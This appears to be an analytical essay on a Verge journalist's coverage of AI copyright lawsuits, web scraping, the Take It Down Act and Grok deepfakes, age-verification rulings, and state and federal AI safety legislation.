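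The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, disputes this in a brief supporting the news organizations suing OpenAI. It argues that training is not transformative, and that a transformative purpose would not settle the matter. It relies heavily on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which Warhol based on a photograph. His foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine, and the Court held that this use had much the same purpose as the photograph, even though Warhol had changed the image.

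Much of the dispute is about which purpose a judge should consider. Extracting statistical patterns from a news article is very different from reading it, but selling a service that answers questions about the news is much closer to what a newspaper does. EFF's argument seems strongest for research tools and weakest for products that a customer might buy in place of the works used to build them.

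The Copyright Alliance also says that a market in training licences now exists, so lost fees should count as harm. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected that argument, but their rulings don't bind the New York court hearing the OpenAI case. The brief cites a 1994 decision against the oil company Texaco, in which the appeals court above the New York court counted lost licence fees as harm because publishers already had a workable way to sell permission to photocopy articles. Each new deal between a publisher and an AI company adds to the evidence of a market for training licences and makes the argument a little less circular.

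### Outputs

Robertson's main criticism of the excitement over the two rulings was that they dealt with training and mostly did not address output, meaning what a model produces in response to a prompt. The authors suing Anthropic did not claim that Claude reproduced their books. Those suing Meta did claim this about Llama, but Chhabria found that Llama would produce no more than about 50 words of any given work. Robertson pointed out that AI products are "basically useless without output" and that permission to scan novels does little to settle whether an image generator may help people make pictures of Minions.

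Her leading example was *The New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI, filed in December 2023. It began partly with a claim that ChatGPT could repeat large sections of the paper's articles word for word. Robertson has followed the case in short posts. One linked to a report on a hearing, with the takeaway "everyone seems confused". Another described a 2023 chat in which *Times* staff discussed an "internal ChatGPT equivalent", which OpenAI's co-defendant Microsoft had produced in the case. The chat is mildly embarrassing for the *Times*, but a newspaper can use AI and still object to a company copying its articles.

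In early November 2026, the case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling and involved 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI had just published excerpts from 20 supporting briefs, several of which argue against market dilution. The US government also supports OpenAI, and told the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

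OpenAI's selection did not include a filing from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither party. According to Rijo, Wikimedia thinks the training was probably fair use, but that ChatGPT fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. This adds to Robertson's distinction because a chatbot can copy an article published after its training ended, and a ruling on training would not resolve that kind of copying.

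PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports the publishers' claim that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training Claude and in its outputs. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the training was fair use and that users cause any lyrics to appear. The argument about users resembles the one in defamation law about users who coax a chatbot into making an accusation, and it has the same limit. It is stronger when a user spends an hour extracting a chorus than when a user asks for a song about heartbreak and gets a famous one.

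Judge Eumi Lee heard arguments on October 21, 2026 without ruling, and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that by October 30 she was calling Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complaining that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue. Her difficulty supports Robertson's warning that fair use would apply differently from case to case. An exact copy of a verse and a mix of borrowed phrases may need separate fair use analyses, even when the same model produced both.

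A company can lose a copyright case even when its system's output is harmless. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Ross Intelligence, a legal search startup that had trained its system on summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) notes that Ross's system wrote nothing new and only returned passages from judges' opinions, which nobody owns. Ross still lost because it had copied Westlaw's material for a very similar purpose, to build a direct competitor.

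Most chatbots are less obvious replacements for a single product, and the court stressed that Ross's AI was not generative. Even so, lawyers expect plaintiffs to test the reasoning in other AI cases soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright when there are very few ways to express an idea. A short, accurate statement of a legal rule is a plausible example.

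### Scraping and the Internet Archive

Some websites have limited access to their pages without waiting for the courts. In August 2025, Reddit restricted the Internet Archive, a non-profit library whose Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of web pages. Reddit said AI companies had been collecting its users' posts from those copies. Robertson wrote that the war over AI scraping, the automated copying of web pages in bulk, was "undercutting a load-bearing part of the internet".

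The phrase is apt because reporters and researchers rely on the Wayback Machine to show what a page said before someone changed or deleted it, often years after anyone thought the page was important. Reddit had its reasons, since it sells access to its posts and objected that the archive kept material users had removed. But historians who lose the free copies usually can't buy a licence, as an AI company can.

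Copyright law is little help to the archive here, because fair use is a defence for someone who has copied a work and doesn't require a website to let anyone in. If AI companies win the right to train without paying, websites may have more reason to block them. If the companies lose, websites will have more to sell, and free copies will be a bigger threat to the price they can charge. Either result could leave the archive with less of the web to save. Alsup's distinction between buying and pirating books doesn't solve this, because the books Anthropic bought were printed and came without the technical locks and contract terms that Robertson noted publishers can attach to digital ones.

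She has also linked to other writing on who loses when access is restricted, including Molly White's warning about free knowledge projects. In a post on The Verge's *Copyright* page, she recommended a thread about AI content deals by Blake Reid, a law professor in Colorado. Reid concluded that copyright does not give many of the people it affects "a seat at the table". Reddit's dispute with the archive fits that conclusion well, since the readers who lost access had no part in the decision.

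### The Verge's owners and their AI deals

Robertson's employers have a financial interest in these disputes. Vox Media, which owned The Verge until June 2026, had a content and technology deal with OpenAI. In February 2025, it joined Condé Nast, Politico and other publishers in suing Cohere, a company that sells AI to businesses. Robertson's colleague Richard Lawler wrote on The Verge's copyright page that the publishers listed 4,000 examples of Cohere's system repeating articles or summarizing them closely enough to replace them.

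The current owner, Penske Media, was already Vox Media's largest shareholder before the sale, according to its announcement. It sued Google in September 2025 over AI Overviews, the feature at issue in the Munich case. Penske argues that Google uses its power over search to make publishers supply material for the summaries. This is mainly a competition claim, so it could succeed or fail regardless of how courts rule on fair use.

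A ruling that AI companies must pay for training would probably help both owners by raising the price of licences. Robertson disclosed the OpenAI deal in her June 2025 analysis and cited such deals as evidence against former Meta executive Nick Clegg's claim that requiring artists' permission would "basically kill the AI industry". A publisher would welcome that argument more than her doubt, a few lines later, that licence fees could do much for the next generation of artists.

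## Deepfake, age-check and AI safety laws, and who enforces them

An author can sue over copyright and a radio host can sue for defamation, but some internet laws do little unless a government agency chooses to enforce them. Robertson's most forceful opinion essay, *The Take It Down Act isn’t a law, it’s a weapon*, is about one of these. She argued in 2025, while the bill was still before Congress, that the Trump administration would use it against enemies and excuse its friends. She agreed that NCII, meaning sexual images of a real person shared without consent, was a serious problem that AI was making worse, and wrote that the bill could be a positive step in a "normal world".

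### What the Take It Down Act requires

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, immediately making it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 19, 2026, sites and apps that mainly host users' posts have also had to give people a way to request removal. They must take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these removal rules, as it announced the day they took effect (FTC, 2026).

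Victims do not need an account on the platform to complain, and the penalty can reach $53,088 per violation, according to Gizmodo's *FTC’s Strict Anti-Deepfake Rule Kicks in Today* (2026). If each ignored request counts as one violation, ignoring 1,000 requests could bring about $53 million in penalties.

Congress did not change Section 230 when it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) explains that the law makes a failure to comply an unfair or deceptive business practice. That makes the FTC responsible for punishing platforms, and the act does not let victims sue a platform that is slow to comply.

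Supporters of the Take It Down Act had a strong case for a removal deadline. In October 2023, classmates used "nudify" tools to turn two high school students' social media photos into fake explicit images, and the families later asked Congress for a federal law. Miers recounts this in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, although she opposes the act and calls it "a weapon of mass censorship". A teenager needs such pictures gone before the whole school sees them, and a lawsuit takes far too long. Nearly all states already had some ban on NCII, but Robertson acknowledged that these bans typically did not deal with the platforms.

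But images can spread widely within 48 hours. In February 2024, Robertson linked to a *Washington Post* report on fake nude images of the comedian Bobbi Althoff on X, Musk's social network. One video post had more than 5 million views by the time X removed it, and another popular post directing people to the video was still up after 30 hours. X could have left both posts up that long and still met the new deadline, which starts only when someone complains. Kaylee Williams, a doctoral researcher at Columbia University, told Gizmodo that victims still have to find and report the images themselves, which can be traumatic.

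EFF mainly objected that the act's broad definitions and weak safeguards would lead people to misuse it against lawful posts. Trump gave critics evidence for this concern when he told Congress in March 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too".

### Robertson's case against the act

Robertson thought the usual debate over how much lawful speech to risk in exchange for protecting victims had become irrelevant, because "you're probably not getting the trade".

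Platforms have a legal reason to remove images under the Take It Down Act only if they expect the FTC to punish them for refusing. In Robertson's view, the administration enforced laws selectively and, at the time, favoured three of the biggest social networks. Elon Musk owned X and also ran DOGE, a cost-cutting body that seemed able to cut the FTC's funding. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had pleased Trump by abandoning fact-checking. The government was also supposedly about to own half of TikTok. Robertson could not see the FTC stepping in even if X ignored the act completely. She asked the offices of its Senate sponsors, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, how the agency might enforce it against X, but had received no answer by publication.

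She expected other services to bear the risk. Musk and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had both attacked Wikipedia, and she thought trolls could fill it with deepfakes to give the FTC an excuse to investigate. She also worried about encrypted messaging, because a company that cannot read its users' messages cannot easily find an image in them. She thought Apple might weaken its encryption to avoid liability, or Trump might offer to leave the company alone in return for investment in American factories.

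Robertson did think prosecutors could use the act's criminal ban against people who make and spread these images, though powerful offenders might escape. She also suggested looking to state lawmakers, who still seemed serious about governing, and to protests, boycotts and exposés that might embarrass companies into acting.

Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years to make spreading NCII a crime, gave a warning similar to hers about selective enforcement, Feiner reported in *X’s deepfake machine is infuriating policymakers around the globe* in January 2026.

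### The Grok images and the first months of enforcement

Feiner was writing about Grok, which was accepting requests on X to create AI images of women, and in some cases apparent minors, stripped down to bikinis. Some reports described more explicit images. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and India responded quickly. The FTC said little and did not reply to Feiner's questions, while the Justice Department promised to prosecute people who produced or possessed sexual images of children.

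This looked much like what Robertson had predicted, but the 48-hour duty would not take effect for another four months, so the FTC could not yet enforce it against X. The agency could have announced an investigation, as requested by Representative Madeleine Dean, who helped lead the House version of the bill.

Some of the act's supporters also overstated what it does. Representative María Elvira Salazar said it was illegal to make, share or keep such images up, but the criminal ban covers publishing them, not making them. Klobuchar said the act would soon require X to change. X would have to remove intimate images after complaints, but the act does not require Grok to refuse requests for new ones, and pictures of women in bikinis may not count as intimate images.

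Prosecutions of individuals have gone roughly as Robertson hoped. In April 2026, federal prosecutors won the first conviction under the act, against a 37-year-old man from Columbus, Ohio. He had used more than 120 AI platforms and models to make and distribute sexual images of minors and of women who had not consented. Police have also arrested people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, sometimes after X reported them, according to Mike Masnick of Techdirt. Besides possible FTC action, xAI faces private lawsuits over Grok's images.

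There is less evidence on platforms. Before the May deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 companies, including X, Meta and TikTok, to remind them of the new duty. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reported that the agency then warned 12 nudify websites that they could face legal action. The FTC's template for those letters states that they do not reflect a formal finding of a violation. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still inviting complaints, and the agency does not appear to have sued any platform under the act.

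None of this tests Robertson's prediction well. Sending X a letter takes little effort, and nudify sites have few political allies. But the lack of a suit against X doesn't prove favouritism if the FTC has sued nobody. To show selective enforcement under this act, a critic would need a company that the FTC punished and a comparable one that it spared.

Robertson's broader claim, that the FTC goes after the administration's opponents, has more support. In June 2026, the agency sued a transgender health nonprofit a month after a federal court had found that its investigation of the group violated the First Amendment. Masnick called the suit an attempt to punish speech. The FTC brought it without using the Take It Down Act, but Robertson had anticipated this point. She argued that judges can quickly throw out a baseless claim, while a new statute gives officials a new pretext and may take courts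 years to interpret.

Her assumption about favoured companies looks weaker for TikTok, which agreed to pay $400 million to settle the Justice Department's claims that it illegally collected young children's data, according to Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*. The Biden administration brought that case, but Trump's could have dropped it. In May 2026, X asked the FTC to cancel or change a 2022 order that makes it report regularly on how it handles users' data. Budington (2026), in *EFF and Allies*, urged the agency to refuse. If the FTC agreed, that would be better evidence of favour than its silence about Grok. Musk left DOGE in May 2025, though Feiner still described him as having close ties to the government in January 2026.

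The FTC does not appear to have used the act against Wikipedia or an encrypted service either. Meta dropped end-to-end encryption from Instagram's messages in March 2026, but the legal pressure Robertson described that month came from New Mexico, which had argued in court that encryption helped Meta harm children. She had feared such pressure would come from the federal government.

Other states have been as active as she expected, with mixed results. Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued to block it. Masnick, who thinks such apps deserve public contempt, called the law badly drafted and "pretty clearly unconstitutional".

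### Would her argument defeat every content law?

Robertson acknowledged that her argument could seem to count against almost any law about online content, since bad officials could abuse nearly all of them. Civil liberties advocates often tell people to imagine the worst possible person interpreting a law, and she admitted that this can sound too cynical, because eventually "no law makes sense". She answered that the objection depends on having a Congress that cares whether the executive obeys it, and a president who isn't constantly signalling that he will turn laws into weapons. She still accepted that, for the near future, any bill regulating internet content would carry similar risks.

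This answer is a reasonable warning about the next few years, but laws usually outlast the president who signs them. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a later FTC could enforce the 48-hour duty fairly, using a complaint system that already exists. Robertson's argument better supports changing who enforces the law. If victims could sue platforms themselves, they would not have to wait for the FTC, though people who wanted lawful posts removed could sue too.

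Her later writing fits that version of the argument better. In a February 2026 column, *America desperately needs new privacy laws*, Robertson urged lawmakers to act, though she repeated that laws don't work if the government won't enforce them fairly. She described proposals including an independent data protection agency and a right for individuals to sue.

### Age verification after *Paxton*

On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* to uphold a Texas law that makes some websites check their visitors' ages. The law applies to sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors, and requires them to use "reasonable" methods to confirm that users are 18 or older (Lennett and Lima-Strong, *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*, 2025). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that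 the First Amendment does not entitle adults to skip an age check, and he called any burden on them "incidental", according to Bloomberg Government's *Age Verification Ruling Tees Up Social Media Clash* (2025).

The word "incidental" determined which legal test applied. When a law directly restricts what adults may read or watch, the government usually has to show that no less restrictive measure would work. A law that burdens speech only incidentally faces an easier test. The Court had thrown out online age checks in the early 2000s, but Thomas reasoned that the internet had changed too much for those decisions to apply.

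In *The Supreme Court just upended internet law, and I have questions*, Robertson focused on the ruling's practical effects, starting with privacy. Thomas had compared age checks to showing identification at a liquor store. A shop assistant usually glances at the card and hands it back, but Robertson pointed out that online checks usually collect information linking people to some of their most sensitive browsing. She also thought the ruling had reversed companies' incentives. While the courts were still deciding, supporters of age checks had good reason to protect privacy, because a leak would have helped their opponents. Afterwards, companies could gain more by exploiting the data, though she acknowledged that deliberate invasions of privacy might not happen. She was arguing from incentives and did not show an actual breach, and companies still have some reason to fear lawsuits and lost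 customers.

She then asked whether Pornhub would return to Texas, where it had blocked visitors in protest at the law. She thought its parent company, Aylo, might decide that holding out cost too much, since 21 other states had similar laws. Aylo had just agreed to introduce age checks in the UK.

Her last question was "What is porn?" The Texas law exempts material with serious social value, but she worried that hostile state attorneys general would still go after sex education sites or resources for LGBTQ people. Even without a prosecution, sites would act on "what website operators believe the courts believe is obscene". A small fiction forum might delete its explicit stories because that is cheaper than paying a lawyer to work out whether they make up a third of the site. This is the most persuasive part of the article, since no judge would ever review the forum's decision. It also qualifies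 her earlier hope in the states, because attorneys general may enforce in bad faith a law that legislators passed sincerely.

The ruling is narrower than some headlines implied. EFF, which thinks the Court was wrong, stresses that the Court's reasoning covers certain sexual material, not age limits in general. Robertson kept that distinction in February 2026, when she wrote that several states now required age checks for essentially every app on a phone and that the Supreme Court seemed likely to consider the policy.

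### Children's safety and control of social networks

Robertson was sceptical of political control over online speech before Trump returned to office. In February 2024, she posted live from the Supreme Court arguments in the NetChoice cases, a technology trade group's challenge to Texas and Florida laws limiting how social networks moderate posts. She called the laws "explicitly pro-Republican". When Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 depended on platforms acting as common carriers, which must serve everyone as a phone company does, she called this a "weird take", noting that Congress had passed Section 230 partly to avoid punishing services for moderating. That July, the justices sent both cases back to lower courts.

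She has written less about the Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA, which would regulate how platforms treat minors. Her Take It Down essay mentions only the bill's narrow failure in 2024. Feiner (2024) gave The Verge's longer account in *The Kids Online Safety Act’s last stand*. On June 29, 2026, the House voted 267–117 for a package that included a version of KOSA without its "duty of care", according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). LaCasse reported in *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills* that a Senate committee advanced KOSA on August 5.

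Courts have moved faster than Congress. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles held Meta liable for harming minors. Robertson thought the appeal of punishing Meta was obvious but the effect on everyone else much less clear. The legal scholar Eric Goldman told her to expect stronger efforts to keep children off social media, which he said would hurt teenagers who depend on it for support. Meta later reached a $17.1 billion settlement with a group of state attorneys general. Florida's attorney general cited the settlement when he asked a court to make Meta verify users' ages, according to Law360's *Florida AG Seeks To Force Meta To Curb Addictive Features*. His request is an early sign that Goldman was right about the pressure for restrictions, but it doesn't yet show whether they would hurt teenagers.

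### AI safety bills and federal policy

Apart from companion-chatbot bills, Robertson has written very little about laws aimed at AI models themselves. When California's Senate passed SB 1047 in August 2024, she wrote a two-sentence post. In it, she said that the vote was widely expected and that Governor Gavin Newsom had until the end of September to decide, but gave no opinion of the bill.

Her colleague Wes Davis covered the bill more fully in The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill*. The bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to be able to shut a model down completely, protect it against unsafe modifications, and test whether it could cause critical harm. Newsom vetoed it that September, saying it might give the public a false sense of security. He also announced a working group whose report helped shape a replacement, according to KQED's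 *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. He signed the replacement, SB 53, on September 29, 2025 (Governor of California, 2025). It relies more on disclosure, requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and also protects whistleblowers.

Trump has tried to limit state AI laws like these. He revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety after returning to office, and in December 2025 he signed an order calling for a national framework to override conflicting state laws. Until Congress passes one, his administration is to act against the state laws it considers most onerous, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). The order cannot cancel those laws by itself. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Congress can override some state AI laws through legislation,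 but a president generally cannot do so alone. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill for a national system, which WLF (2026) described as the latest attempt at federal preemption.

Robertson does not appear to have published a signed article on SB 53, federal preemption, or the change from Biden's AI policy to Trump's. Her distrust of Trump's FTC does not show whether she would prefer state or national rules for AI developers.
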